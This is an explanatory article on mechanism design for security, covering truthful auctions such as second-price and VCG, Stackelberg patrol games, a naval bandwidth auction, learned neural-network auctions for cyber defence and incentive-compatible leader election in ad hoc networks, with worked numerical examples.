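# Mechanism design for security: truthful auctions and protocols for allocating defence resources

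## Why security planners need honest reports, and how rules can obtain them

Mechanism design, a branch of economics and game theory, studies how to write rules for a shared decision when the people it affects have information that the rule-maker lacks and may lie about it. Economists developed it for auctions, taxes and public works. Security planners face much the same problem when they divide patrols, analysts, bandwidth or repair crews among many sites, because they often depend on the people at each site to tell them what the site is worth and what threatens it.

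Suppose that a port, an electricity substation and a warehouse all ask headquarters for the only emergency response team on duty. The team would prevent an expected loss of $9,000 at the port, $7,000 at the substation and $4,000 at the warehouse, but only the manager of each site knows its figure. If headquarters sends the team, free of charge, to whoever claims the largest loss, the warehouse manager risks nothing by claiming $50,000. The port manager expects this and claims $100,000, so headquarters learns nothing about the true losses from either claim.

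Charging the winner the amount claimed stops managers from inflating their claims but encourages them to understate them. A port manager who values the team at 9 (in thousands) gains nothing by claiming 9 and paying 9, so the manager tries to guess the next-highest claim and bid just above it. If the guess is 6 and the substation has honestly claimed 7, the team goes to the substation even though it is worth more at the port. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* works through both failures before giving a payment rule that avoids them.

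### The vocabulary

A participant's *type* is what that participant knows privately, which here is the loss the team would prevent. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns participants' reports into an allocation and, often, payments. The definition goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) recounts that he described a mechanism as a communication system in which people send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages.

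Most of the theory assumes that utility is linear in money. If the mechanism produces allocation *a* and charges a participant *p*, the participant's utility is *v(a) − p*, where *v(a)* is the allocation's monetary value to them. A dollar then counts the same whoever gets the team, and the planner can add up values across sites. This assumption is fairly mild for companies with budgets but poor for, say, two navies.

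A mechanism is *truthful*, or strategyproof, if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In symbols, let *t* be a participant's true type, *s* any other type the participant might claim, and *r* the reports of everyone else. Truthfulness requires

*v(a(t, r)) − p(t, r) ≥ v(a(s, r)) − p(s, r)*

for every *t*, *s* and *r*, with *v* the participant's real valuation on both sides. *Voluntary participation* means that each party does at least as well inside the mechanism as it would by staying out. *Budget balance* means that the mechanism does not pay out more than it collects; some authors call this weak balance and keep the plain term for payments that sum to exactly zero. An allocation is *efficient* if no other allocation has a higher total value to the participants.

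*Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (Chremos and Malikopoulos, 2022) combines these into one optimisation problem, which is to maximise total value subject to honest reports, payments that sum to zero or more, and no loss for any participant. A planner who knew the participants' types could solve it with standard software, but the planner doesn't know them and uses the payments to elicit them.

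### The second-price auction

Headquarters can send the team to the highest bidder and charge that bidder the second-highest bid. If all three managers bid honestly, the port wins with a bid of 9, pays 7 and gains 2. The others pay nothing.

The substation manager's choice shows why nobody should bid anything but their true value. The team is worth 7 to the manager, who can bid honestly, too low or too high. How these bids compare depends on the highest bid from the other two sites.

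| Highest rival bid | Gain from bidding 5 | Gain from bidding 7 (honest) | Gain from bidding 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 (loses the auction) | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 (loses the auction) | 0 (loses the auction) | −2 |

The honest column is never lower than its neighbours. A rival's bid sets the price, so bidding low cannot reduce it and can only lose the manager a team worth more than its price. Bidding high changes the result only when a rival has bid more than 7, and then the manager wins at a loss. The same argument works for any value and any rival bids, so the manager does not need to guess what the others will do.

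The auction also sends the team where it prevents the largest loss, never charges an honest bidder more than the team is worth, and requires no payment from headquarters. The port pays 7, which is exactly what the other sites lose because the port is there, since the substation would otherwise have had the team. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this charge to allocations of many resources at once.

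A planner who is buying a service can run the auction in reverse. If three contractors would repair a damaged relay for 4, 7 and 9, the planner hires the cheapest and pays the second-lowest asking price, 7. Nisan treats this as the same mechanism with costs in place of values. The contractor has no reason to inflate its quote, but the planner pays 3 more than the job costs the contractor in exchange for that honesty.

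### Why designers can confine themselves to honest reports

There are many ways to run such a decision, including several rounds of bidding, haggling, sealed envelopes and points. Because of the *revelation principle*, the designer doesn't have to search through all of them. The principle holds that any result participants reach in equilibrium (a state where no one gains by changing strategy alone) under some set of rules is also the result of a mechanism that asks for their types and in which honesty is an equilibrium.

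The proof starts from how each type of participant would behave under the original rules, including any lying. In a new mechanism, participants report their types and the mechanism carries out that behaviour for them. Anyone who could gain by misreporting to the new mechanism could have gained under the original rules by acting like a different type, and in equilibrium nobody could. So if no truthful mechanism can achieve a given result, no other mechanism can either, at least among those where each participant has a strategy that is best whatever the others do.

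The principle has practical limits. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that the new mechanism may have other equilibria, with worse results than the honest one. Nisan adds that rules with several rounds can greatly reduce communication and computing.

It also has a weaker form, for a weaker kind of honesty. Suppose only the port and the substation compete, and each manager thinks the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If the winner pays the winning bid, in equilibrium each manager bids half of the true value. Following the proof, headquarters can instead ask for the values and charge the winner half of the winning report. Each manager then does best by reporting honestly if the other does too. A port manager with a true value of 8 who reports 8 wins eight times in ten and gains 4 each time, or 3.2 on average, while reporting 6 or 10 brings an average of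 3.0.

Honest reporting is best here only because the other manager is honest and the beliefs are right, a weaker property that economists call Bayesian incentive compatibility. If the port manager learns that the substation always reports 2, he can win the team for 1.05 by reporting 2.1, and would overpay by honestly reporting 8. In the second-price auction, learning the other manager's report gives no advantage. That auction is therefore preferable where participants may spy on one another, or where attacks are so rare that nobody has reliable beliefs about anyone's losses.

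Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that the weaker kind allows an efficient decision on a shared project with an exactly balanced budget, which the VCG mechanism cannot in general achieve. But the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that some people who know their own type would rather stay out, so the scheme works only if participation is compulsory.

### From auctions to the economics of security

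William Vickrey published the idea behind the second-price auction in 1961. Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 extended it to public goods, which everyone enjoys whether or not they have paid, such as clean air or national security. This surprised economists, who had generally believed that people would never reveal what a public good was worth to them. Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson received the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for the general theory.

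Computer scientists came to mechanism design through the internet, where the machines that run a protocol belong to owners with different interests. In 2001, Nisan and Ronen proposed a model of algorithms whose participants all act in their own interest, founding what is now called algorithmic mechanism design. The economics of information security dates from the same year, and Moore (2024), in *Security Economics Knowledge Guide*, credits the Cambridge engineer Ross Anderson with starting it.

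Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, argue that security fails at least as often because of bad incentives as because of bad design, especially when the person guarding a system is not the one who suffers if it fails. For example, American banks generally had to refund disputed card transactions unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually avoid refunds by insisting that their cash machines were secure. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to carelessness among bank staff who knew that customers' complaints would not be taken seriously.

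Mechanism design has had less practical use in security than one might expect. *Strategic Cyber Defense via Reinforcement Learning-Guided Combinatorial Auctions* (2025) still describes its application to cybersecurity as limited compared with economics and networking. This may be partly because security breaks several assumptions that hold fairly well in ordinary auctions.

### Where security departs from the auction room

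One party's security decision can change the risk that others face, an effect economists call an *externality*. Anderson and Moore cite Hal Varian's remark that a sensible consumer might spend $20 to stop a virus from wrecking his own hard disk but not to stop his computer from attacking Microsoft. Fire sprinklers in one flat also lower the danger next door, so the neighbour may decide not to install any.

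This changes how people lie. The warehouse manager exaggerated to get a free team, but someone who has to help pay for a shared defence pretends not to care about it and hopes that the others will buy it anyway. Voluntary participation is also harder to obtain, because a firm that stays out of a joint security scheme may still enjoy its neighbours' protection, whereas a site that stays out of the response-team auction gets nothing. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015) notes that the usual VCG taxes therefore need not satisfy participation and budget balance in security, although they do in many other settings.

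Some participants have no money to bid or are not allowed to use it. In *Mechanism Design for Defense Coordination in Security Games*, Gan, Elkind and colleagues (2020) consider defenders, such as countries patrolling the same waters, who pool their vessels without paying each other. Their main results are impossibility theorems. Payments made honesty worthwhile for the port manager, and without them a planner has far fewer ways to encourage it.

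A hostile party may also bid. The table above assumed that the substation manager cares only about the substation. A manager who wanted to harm the port, and knew its bid, could bid 8.9, lose as before, and raise the port's bill from 7 to 8.9 at no cost to himself. An intruder who controlled the substation's bidding software could do the same. The second-price auction is truthful for bidders who pursue their own gain, but these bidders aim to harm the port. Giannakopoulos's *Mechanism Design and Strong Truthfulness* extends the standard model to malicious and spiteful participants and proposes a stronger form of truthfulness based on punishing those who lie.

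The attacker is outside the mechanism and submits no report, but can observe the allocation and respond to it. When a team is sent to guard a port, for example, an unguarded warehouse becomes a better target. The value of an allocation to anyone depends on the attacker's response, so the planner needs a model of that response.

### The Stackelberg security game

The standard model is the *Stackelberg security game*. A defender commits to a randomised allocation of patrols. The attacker observes the probabilities, but not the day's schedule, and attacks the target that is best for him. A target's *coverage* is the probability that it is protected. Coverage need not add up to the number of patrols, because one patrol can protect several targets. For example, suppose a single patrol chooses between two routes with equal probability, and each route passes the middle one of three targets and one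 of the outer two. The targets then have coverage of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, which adds up to 2.

Jain, An and Tambe, in *Security Games Applied to Real-World*, give the payoffs for a game with two targets.

| Attacked target | Defender, patrol present | Defender, patrol absent | Attacker, patrol present | Attacker, patrol absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −10 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the defender has one patrol. The defender can lose only at target 2, but if the patrol always stays there, the attacker hits target 1 unopposed and the defender gets 0. Always guarding target 1 is worse, because the attacker then hits target 2 and the defender gets −10.

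If the defender randomises, the attacker expects *−c + (1 − c)*, or *1 − 2c*, from attacking a target with coverage *c*, and so prefers the target with less coverage. With coverage of 0.49 on target 1 and 0.51 on target 2, the attacker chooses target 1, and the defender expects 0.49 × 10 = 4.9. This rises towards 5 as the split approaches half and half. At an equal split the attacker is indifferent, and the defender would expect to lose 5 if the attacker chose target 2. Researchers usually assume that the attacker breaks such ties in the defender's favour, because the defender can always force the choice with a tiny shift in coverage. They call the resulting solution a strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

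Unlike most of mechanism design for security, this model has been used in practice. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using it to schedule checkpoints and dog patrols in August 2007, the US Federal Air Marshals Service adopted a version in October 2009, and the Coast Guard followed in the port of Boston in April 2011. *Stackelberg Security Games*, by Sinha, Fang and colleagues, lists further applications, from fare inspection to wildlife protection. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) applies a sequential form of the game to drones.

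The basic model has a single defender who knows the payoffs. Honest reporting matters once the defender has to get them from the people at the targets. Suppose the manager of target 1, who would rather see the attack go elsewhere, reports a loss of 30 from an unguarded attack when the true loss is 0. Based on that report, the defender's expected loss from an attack at even coverage is 10 at target 1 and 5 at target 2. The planner therefore moves the patrol slightly, to 0.51 on target 1 and 0.49 on target 2, and the attacker goes to target 2. The defender's true expected payoff drops from 4.9 to −5.1.

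## Auctions that divide scarce defence resources among units

Headquarters could place a single response team by asking each manager for one figure. With two teams it needs to know more, because a second team may add little to the first or may be what makes the first useful. Suppose that three hospitals want the teams and expect them to prevent these losses, in thousands of dollars:

| Hospital | One team | Both teams |
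|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 12 |
| B | 7 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 11 |

The second team is worth another 3 to A and to B but another 7 to C, which might have two buildings that one team cannot cover. If headquarters auctioned the teams one after the other, C would not know what to bid for the first, since one team is worth only 4 to C unless C also wins the second. A *combinatorial auction* avoids this problem by letting participants bid on combinations of items.

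### The VCG rule for several resources

In the VCG mechanism, each participant reports a value for every combination, and the planner chooses the allocation *b* with the highest total. Let *w_j(b)* be the value that participant *j* reports for that allocation, and let *M_i* be the highest total that the others could reach if participant *i* were absent. Then *i* pays

*p_i = M_i − Σ_{j≠i} w_j(b)*

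which is what the others could have had without *i*, minus what they get with *i* there.

If the hospitals are honest, the best allocation gives one team each to A and B, which prevents a loss of 16. Without A, B and C would get one team each and prevent a loss of 11. With A present, they prevent 7, all of it at B, so A pays 11 − 7 = 4. Without B, A and C would prevent 13, and with B present they prevent 9, so B also pays 4. C gets no team and pays nothing. A's net gain is 5 and B's is 3.

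Suppose that C claims 8 for one team instead of 4. Giving A and C one team each then seems to prevent a loss of 17, so C wins a team. The others would have had 16 without C and now have 9, so C pays 7 for a team worth 4 to it. B also loses its team, A's bill rises from 4 to 7, and the loss actually prevented falls from 16 to 13. A cannot cut its bill by understating its claim for one team. As long as that claim stays above 5, A wins one team and pays 4. Below 5, its bid of 12 for both teams wins instead, and A pays 11 for teams worth 12 to it, gaining 1 rather than 5.

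The general proof takes only a few lines. Participant *i*, whose true value for the allocation is *v_i(b)*, ends up with

*v_i(b) − p_i = [v_i(b) + Σ_{j≠i} w_j(b)] − M_i*

*M_i* depends only on the others, so *i*'s report cannot change it. The report affects the bracket only through the choice of *b*. If *i* reports honestly, the planner chooses the *b* that makes the bracket as large as possible, so no lie can make it larger. This holds whatever the others report.

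An honest participant also never loses by taking part, because the best total with *i* present is at least as high as the best total without *i* (the planner could give *i* nothing). The planner never pays anyone, because the others could do at least as well without *i*. Both conclusions can fail when protecting one site changes the risk at another. The proof also covers only one participant lying alone, and groups that collude or bidders who use false names can gain by manipulating the mechanism.

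### When the best allocation is hard to find

With *m* different items there are 2^*m* − 1 possible combinations, which is 7 for three items, 1,023 for ten and over a million for twenty. *Advancing Differentiable Economics* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2025) points out that choosing the best set of bids that do not overlap is NP-hard. This means no known method is fast on every large case. A planner using VCG has to solve this problem once with everyone included, then once more for each winner, with that winner left out.

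The obvious remedy, a shortcut that finds a good allocation rather than the best one, can destroy truthfulness. Suppose that headquarters accepts the highest bid, then the next highest that still fits, and applies the VCG payment formula to the result. If all three hospitals are honest, A's bid of 12 for both teams comes first and B gets nothing. But if B claims 13 for one team, B's bid comes first and A gets the other team. The shortcut would have produced a value of 12 without B, and A now gets 9, so B pays 3 for a team worth 7 and gains 4 by lying. In this case the lie also happens to raise the allocation's total value from 12 to 16. The proof of truthfulness fails because it assumes that the planner maximises the bracket, which the shortcut doesn't do.

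A planner can keep the guarantee by restricting what people may bid on until the problem is easy to solve exactly. The best-documented military experiment with VCG did this.

### Bandwidth on an emulated naval radio network

Warships in a group share radar data by radio so that they all see the same picture. On LINK-11, an older naval data link, the units transmit in turn and share only 2,250 bits per second. To save capacity, only the ship with the best data on an aircraft or vessel reports it. The other ships don't send their readings, although combining several readings would fix the object's position more accurately.

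Klein, Plakosh and Wallnau, at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, built an emulation loosely based on this network and auctioned spare capacity for the unsent readings (*Using the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Auction Mechanism for Enhanced Bandwidth Allocation*, 2008). In their example, a full cycle of transmissions took over four seconds when every ship reported everything it saw, and just under three when only one ship reported each object. They capped the cycle at 3.34 seconds and auctioned the time between the shorter cycle and that cap.

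The bidders are computer agents acting for the ships, and each auction takes three cycles. In the first, each ship announces how accurate its unsent readings are, based on the errors in range and bearing. In the second, each ship reports its value for every reading on offer, which is the *information gain*, or how much the reading would improve the ship's own picture. Every ship hears every broadcast, so the auctioneer adds up the gains of all the ships that want a reading. In the third, the auctioneer selects the readings with the largest total gain that fit in the available time, announces them, and records what each ship has gained and what it owes.

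Klein and his co-authors assumed that each reading takes the same time to send and that the gains from different readings add up, which rules out cases like hospital C, where two items are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. The task then becomes a *knapsack problem*, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a limited space. A standard algorithm solved it fast enough for the emulated network.

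A ship in this auction can be both buyer and seller, so its payment can be negative. Suppose there is time to send one extra reading. A frigate could send one worth 4 to a destroyer and 3 to a cruiser, or the destroyer could send one worth 5 to the cruiser. The frigate's reading is chosen because its total value, 7, is higher. Without the frigate, the other ships would have received a value of 5, so the frigate's payment is 5 − 7 = −2, a credit of 2. The destroyer and the cruiser each pay nothing. The auctioneer therefore pays out 2 and collects nothing, which matters little if the payments are points in a ledger but would require a subsidy if they were dollars.

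Selling also lets a ship lie in a new way, by exaggerating how good its data are. Suppose the destroyer overstates its accuracy so much that its reading seems worth 50 to the cruiser. Its reading now wins, and the destroyer misses the frigate's, which was worth 4 to it. If the auctioneer bases the destroyer's credit on the cruiser's actual gain, the destroyer gets 5 − 3 = 2, because the cruiser got 5 and would have had 3 without the destroyer's reading. That is less than the 4 the destroyer would have had by being honest. If the auctioneer uses the claimed value instead, the credit is 50 − 3 = 47.

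Klein and colleagues' proof of truthfulness covers the first case, because it values the outcome by the data that ships actually send. But in their protocol the auctioneer records the payments when announcing the winners, before the ships have sent the extra readings. A working version would need to correct the accounts afterwards, and someone would have to measure how much each reading had helped.

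Their test results fit the theory. A ship that overstated its data quality tenfold received a payment it would not have received by being honest, but the information it lost was worth more than the payment. When two ships did this at once, both were worse off and a third, honest ship was better off. The researchers took this as a sign that ships could profit by colluding and sharing the proceeds. Any deception reduced the group's overall information gain.

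These results are snapshots of single runs, and Klein and his co-authors describe their tests as far from exhaustive. They did not measure whether a better picture led to better decisions. The emulated link could run no slower than 5,000 bits per second, over twice the real link's capacity, so the auction's messages would take up a larger share of the real link's capacity. By default, the auction took up three of every fifteen cycles, and nobody sent extra readings during those three.

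### What can stand in for money

In the LINK-11 study, payments for bandwidth are entries in an account of how much each ship contributed to the group's information, rather than the captain's own money. After an operation, senior officers would use these accounts in reviews that lead to promotions and other rewards. Klein, Moreno and colleagues, in *Computational Mechanism Design for Allocating Tactical Network Bandwidth*, call this doctrine "hypothesized, but plausible". They add a second motive, that each ship's survival depends on the group's survival and therefore on the group's information.

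The second motive is weaker than it looks. If captains cared only about the group, they would have no reason to lie and the navy would not need an auction. The auction is useful when they care partly about their own ship, and then its truthfulness depends on the promotions. Captains must value one unit of credit exactly as much as one unit of information. A captain about to retire may not care about credit at all, and one desperate for promotion may care about it too much.

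The auction could also be unfair. In the emulation, the ship with the best radar already reported every object within its range as part of its duties. It had nothing left to sell, so it bought data from the others and had high payments and a low score. Klein and his co-authors also constructed cases in which a ship with reporting duties had a negative payoff, because the auction gave it no credit for data it had already sent. Promoting officers on the basis of these scores would penalise those on the ship that contributed most.

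An organisation could instead give units points to spend, and the LINK-11 researchers suggest virtual currency as a subject for further work. But a points budget also causes distortions. If hospital A has only 3 points left, it cannot pay its bill of 4, however honestly it bids. If points expire at the end of the year, every unit has a reason to use up its remaining points in December. If they don't expire, a unit has to guess how badly it will need them later, and its best bid again depends on what it expects others to do.

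Real budgets are another possibility where the units are public agencies. The US federal government relies on state and local agencies to report the risks in their areas, then distributes resources to them. Samuel and Guikema (2012), in *Resource Allocation for Homeland Defense*, model this as a game between a principal, such as Congress, and many agencies that know more than it does. Most models of attack and defence treat the defender as a single decision-maker, but Samuel and Guikema show that ignoring conflicts of interest within the defending team leads to a worse allocation.

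They apply results from agency theory, which studies contracts between a principal and better-informed agents. They cite Theodore Groves's *Incentives in Teams* (1973). Earlier theorists of teams had assumed all members share the organisation's goal. Groves observed that members may pursue different goals, especially when leaders lack the information to monitor them.

In its simplest form, a Groves payment is a bonus equal to the total value that everyone else reports for the chosen allocation. Each agency's own benefit plus its bonus then equals the total benefit to all agencies, so it has no reason to mislead the principal. For the three hospitals, the scheme would pay 7 to A, 9 to B and 16 to C, or 32 in all, to place two teams that prevent a loss of 16. The VCG mechanism makes this affordable by subtracting *M_i* from each bonus. The amounts subtracted are 11, 13 and 16, so A and B each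 pay 4, and C pays and receives nothing.

The payments are still awkward inside a government, and *Incentive-based Decentralization* calls them a significant disadvantage of such schemes. If headquarters deducts A's payment of 4 from A's next security grant, A loses protection that it may need, and its patients bear the loss rather than the manager who bid. If headquarters later makes up the difference, the charge no longer deters misreporting. Headquarters can return money without weakening this deterrent only if the amount each agency gets back does not depend on that agency's own report.

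### Auctions learned by neural networks

Some researchers let a neural network learn the rules of an auction instead of deriving them. Dütting and colleagues introduced the approach with RegretNet in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017). One network turns the bids into probabilities that each bidder gets each item, and a second sets the payments. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) describes the training. The program draws many sets of simulated values, computes the revenue from honest bids, and searches for the lie that would gain each bidder the most. That gain is the bidder's *regret*. The program then adjusts both networks to raise revenue and reduce regret. The auction would be truthful if regret were zero for every possible set of reports.

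These systems usually aim to maximise revenue because VCG already achieves the highest total value, and nobody has found a general formula for the truthful auction that earns the most from several different items. But revenue is an odd goal for a defender. A seller can often earn more by refusing to sell an item to bidders who offer too little, which in defence could leave a repair crew idle while a site needs it.

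Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026), in *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design*, measured this conflict in a simulated auction of take-off and landing slots at Washington National Airport. They trained the network with different weights on revenue and on total value to the airlines:

| Auction | Revenue | Total value to airlines |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | $139,000 | $819,000 |
| Learned, all weight on total value | $150,000 | $814,000 |
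| Learned, equal weights | $376,000 | $625,000 |
| Learned, all weight on revenue | $391,000 | $418,000 |

With all the weight on revenue, the auction raised nearly three times as much as VCG but lost about half of the value. An airport that needs the money might find one of the middle settings attractive. A defence organisation charging its own units has little reason to give up any protection for revenue, because the payments only move money between its own accounts.

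### An auction for defensive actions on thirteen hosts

The same three researchers had applied a learned auction to cyber defence in September 2025, in *Strategic Cyber Defense via Reinforcement Learning-Guided Combinatorial Auctions*. They used CAGE Challenge 2, a simulation in which an automated defender protects a manufacturing plant's network of 13 hosts (user machines, enterprise machines and servers). A scripted attacker gets in through phishing and moves from machine to machine. The auction takes place before the attack and divides three defensive actions (Analyse, Remove and Restore) among the hosts. Each host can bid on any of the seven combinations of actions, but the auction can award each action to only one host.

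The bids come from the defence agent that won the original challenge. Such an agent learns a *Q-value* for each action, which is an estimate of the total future reward if it takes that action now and carries on as usual. The researchers took these estimates for each host and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. The value of a combination is the sum of its actions' values, adjusted for how they interact:

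*v(S) = Σ Q(a) ± θ(|S| − 1)²ε*

Here |*S*| is the number of actions, *θ* sets the strength of the interaction and *ε* is a random number between 0 and 1. The sign is minus if the actions overlap and plus if they reinforce one another. For example, if two overlapping actions are worth 0.5 and 0.3, *θ* is 0.1 and *ε* is 0.5, the pair is worth 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75.

The auction network is CAFormer, which Pham and her co-authors had developed earlier that year. It uses transformer layers, the type of network behind large language models, and treats bidders alike regardless of the order in which they appear. During training, the program tries to minimise

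*L = −(1 − γ) log(1 + revenue) + γ × (sum of all hosts' regrets)*

so a higher *γ* puts more weight on honesty and less on revenue. (The 2025 paper prints the minus sign inside the logarithm, which gives no real number once revenue exceeds 1. The version here follows the form in the 2026 airport paper.)

Average regret came close to zero within 10,000 training steps. When hosts bid honestly, the network mostly awarded Remove, alone or with Analyse, and often favoured ordinary user machines over enterprise ones. The researchers suggest that this makes sense because attackers use user machines as stepping stones. When hosts misreported, the awards spread more evenly over the combinations, but the ranking of the hosts stayed mostly the same. The researchers concluded that the auction is not fully truthful but is robust to misreporting.

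An auction can be truthful even if a false bid changes who receives resources. Hospital C's lie changed the VCG allocation too, but left C worse off. Regret measures how much a bidder can gain by lying, which is what matters for honesty. The change in allocation would still matter if an intruder controlled a host's bids and wanted to draw defenders away from other machines, since the intruder wouldn't care what the host paid.

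A more basic difficulty is that no one in this experiment has private information. As the researchers acknowledge, all the values come from one central agent trained to protect the whole network. A planner who has that agent can read off the values and allocate the actions directly, as the researchers did for comparison using standard optimisation software. An auction would be worth running if thirteen different owners each knew something about their own machine that the planner did not.

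The rescaling also affects what voluntary participation means. Some of the original Q-values were as low as −11. After rescaling, zero represents the worst entry in the table rather than doing nothing, so a host that pays less than its rescaled value may be no better off than one that stays out.

*Strategic Cyber Defense via Reinforcement Learning-Guided Combinatorial Auctions* reports a correlation of 0.964 (p-value 0.036) between the awards to hosts and the number of defensive actions they received in the simulation, as evidence that the auction sets sensible priorities. These figures fit a sample of four data points rather than thirteen, because with four points the p-value of an ordinary correlation is exactly one minus its absolute value. The figures for enterprise machines fit three points. They include a perfect rank correlation with a stated p-value of 0.00, but chance alone would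 put three items in exactly the right order one time in six.

The correlation with the attacker's activity, which would be more informative, is 0.529, with a p-value of 0.47. The awards are based on a defence agent's values, so it is also unsurprising that they match where the defence is active. The paper reports no simulation run that applied the auction's awards, so it gives no evidence that they would stop more attacks than the simpler methods.

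### How far to trust a regret near zero

The accuracy of a regret estimate depends on how well the search finds profitable lies. The usual search starts from random false bids and adjusts them step by step to raise the liar's profit. It can get stuck on a lie that no small change improves, even when a very different lie would be far more profitable.

*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) retested four learned auctions with a better search. This search first tries about a thousand bids on each item separately, keeping the bidder's other bids honest, and then starts the step-by-step search from the best lies found. With three bidders and ten items, RegretNet's regret stayed at 0.0016, the figure found with its developers' settings. For RegretFormer, which like CAFormer uses transformer layers, regret rose from 0.005 to 0.366, in an auction with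 a total revenue of 6.18. In a smaller auction with two bidders and two items, the new search found over 400 times as much regret as the original search in one version of RegretFormer.

Some of the original estimates were impossibly low. A bidder can always choose to lie about just one item, so the true regret is at least the gain from the best single-item lie. For a third system, ALGnet, that gain was 0.00217, but the original estimate of regret was 0.00156. More computing power helps, but in the largest test the old method took 217 hours to reach a figure that the new method found in just over one hour.

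You et al. did not test CAFormer, but CAFormer relies on the same kind of search. Its near-zero regret on the 13-host network therefore shows that the search found no very profitable lie, and the true regret may be higher.

For single-item auctions, researchers can verify truthfulness exactly instead of relying on search. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) used exact optimisation to check single-item RegretNet auctions and verified that every one it reports is fully truthful. This is feasible because it is enough to check that a higher bid never reduces a bidder's chance of winning. The right payments then follow from the allocation. There is no such simple test for auctions of several items.

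Learned combinatorial auctions also award probabilities, which a planner may be unable to deliver. Suppose that three hosts each have a one-half chance of getting a pair of actions. The first host's pair is Analyse and Remove, the second's is Remove and Restore, and the third's is Analyse and Restore. Each action appears in two pairs, so its probabilities add up to 1 and the allocation passes CAFormer's checks. But any two of the pairs share an action, so the planner can serve only one host at a time. The hosts' chances therefore can't total more than 1, and the network has awarded 1.5.

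The original CAFormer paper assumed that its allocations could always be carried out as lotteries. Pham and colleagues corrected this in their airport paper and added a procedure that finds a nearby lottery the planner can run. On the airport data, the lottery matched the network's probabilities almost exactly in all 20,000 test cases. They caution that turning probabilities into actual awards and prices can change what a bidder gains by lying, and that they have not shown regret stays low after this step.

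## Truthful reports from computers in a network: who keeps watch and who is repaired first

In the thirteen-host experiment, one central agent supplied every bid, so no host had private information, whereas devices in a *mobile ad hoc network* do. These phones, radios or sensors pass on one another's traffic without a base station, so there is no obvious place to run an intrusion detection system, the software that inspects traffic for signs of attack. Usually one device, the leader, runs the system for a group of neighbours, which drains its battery.

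Most schemes choose the leader at random, according to *A game-theoretic intrusion detection model for mobile ad hoc networks* (2008). Devices with little power left then run out sooner, which shortens the life of the whole group. Choosing the device with the most power to spare would be better, but only each device's owner knows how much power it has left. An owner who wants the protection without the work can set the device to report a nearly empty battery.

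### Electing the cheapest leader

Mohammed, Otrok and colleagues (2011), in *Mechanism Design-Based Secure Leader Election Model for Intrusion Detection in MANET*, treat the choice of leader as a purchase. A device's type is its *cost of analysis*, the cost to it of inspecting the group's traffic, which rises as its battery runs down. Each device reports a cost, the group elects the device that reports the lowest, and the leader receives a payment equal to the second-lowest reported cost. This is the same reverse auction that hired a contractor to repair the relay, except that the leader supplies battery power instead of labour.

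Suppose devices A, B and C have costs of 3, 5 and 8. If all three report honestly, A becomes leader, receives 5 and gains 2. Without the payment, A's owner would lose 3 and would claim a cost above 5 to avoid leading. With the payment, none of the following lies helps the liar.

| Lie | Result | Liar's gain if honest | Liar's gain from the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claims 4 | A leads and receives 5 | 2 | 2 |
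| A claims 6 | B leads and receives 6 | 2 | 0 |
| B claims 2 | B leads and receives 3 | 0 | −2 |
| C claims 4 | A leads and receives 4 | 0 | 0 |

Mohammed and his co-authors give one version for networks already divided into groups and another in which groups form through local elections. Neither requires flooding the whole network with messages. In simulations, their elections spread the work more evenly and kept more devices running for longer than choosing leaders at random or choosing the best-connected devices.

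That is good evidence for electing devices with plenty of power. It is weaker evidence that devices will report honestly. That claim depends on the theorem about second-price payments, which assumes that owners value the payment as much as the battery power they give up.

### Reputation as payment

A group of radios has no bank to handle payments, so Mohammed and colleagues reward the leader with reputation instead. Later leaders give more protection to devices with better reputations, so the devices' owners have a reason to earn them. This reward comes from the network itself, unlike the promotions that might reward naval captains for sharing data.

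But the value of a point of reputation may change. Suppose that three devices each start with 10 points and that the leader divides 100 packet inspections among them in proportion to their points. Each device gets about 33. After A has led once and earned 5 points, its share is 15/35, or about 43 inspections. If it leads again and earns another 5 points, its share is 20/40, or 50 inspections. The first 5 points brought A about ten more inspections and the next 5 only about seven, although the work was the same both times.

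Dividing a fixed number of inspections also makes the losers care how many points the winner earns. B's share falls from 33 inspections to 28.6 when A earns 5 points, but only to 29.4 when A earns 4. B's owner can limit the loss by reporting a cost of 4 instead of 5. The lie is risky, because B would have to lead at a loss if A's cost turned out to be between 4 and 5. Still, the proof for the second-price auction doesn't rule it out, because that proof assumes losers don't care what the winner receives. The group could instead promise a fixed number of inspections per point, but it might then promise more than the leader can inspect.

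### Making the leader do the work

The election selects the right device as leader, but A could then gain 5 points instead of 2 by inspecting nothing. The 2008 model therefore adds *checkers*, other devices that monitor the leader and expose it if it fails to inspect.

How often the checkers must catch a shirking leader depends on the punishment. Let *c* be the leader's cost, *p* its payment, *F* the fine in reputation and *q* the chance of catching a leader that shirks. A caught leader loses the payment and also pays the fine. Shirking doesn't pay if

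*(1 − q)p − qF ≤ p − c*, which is the same as *q ≥ c/(p + F)*

A has a cost of 3 and is paid 5, so the checkers must catch shirking at least 60% of the time if there is no fine, or 20% of the time if the fine is 10.

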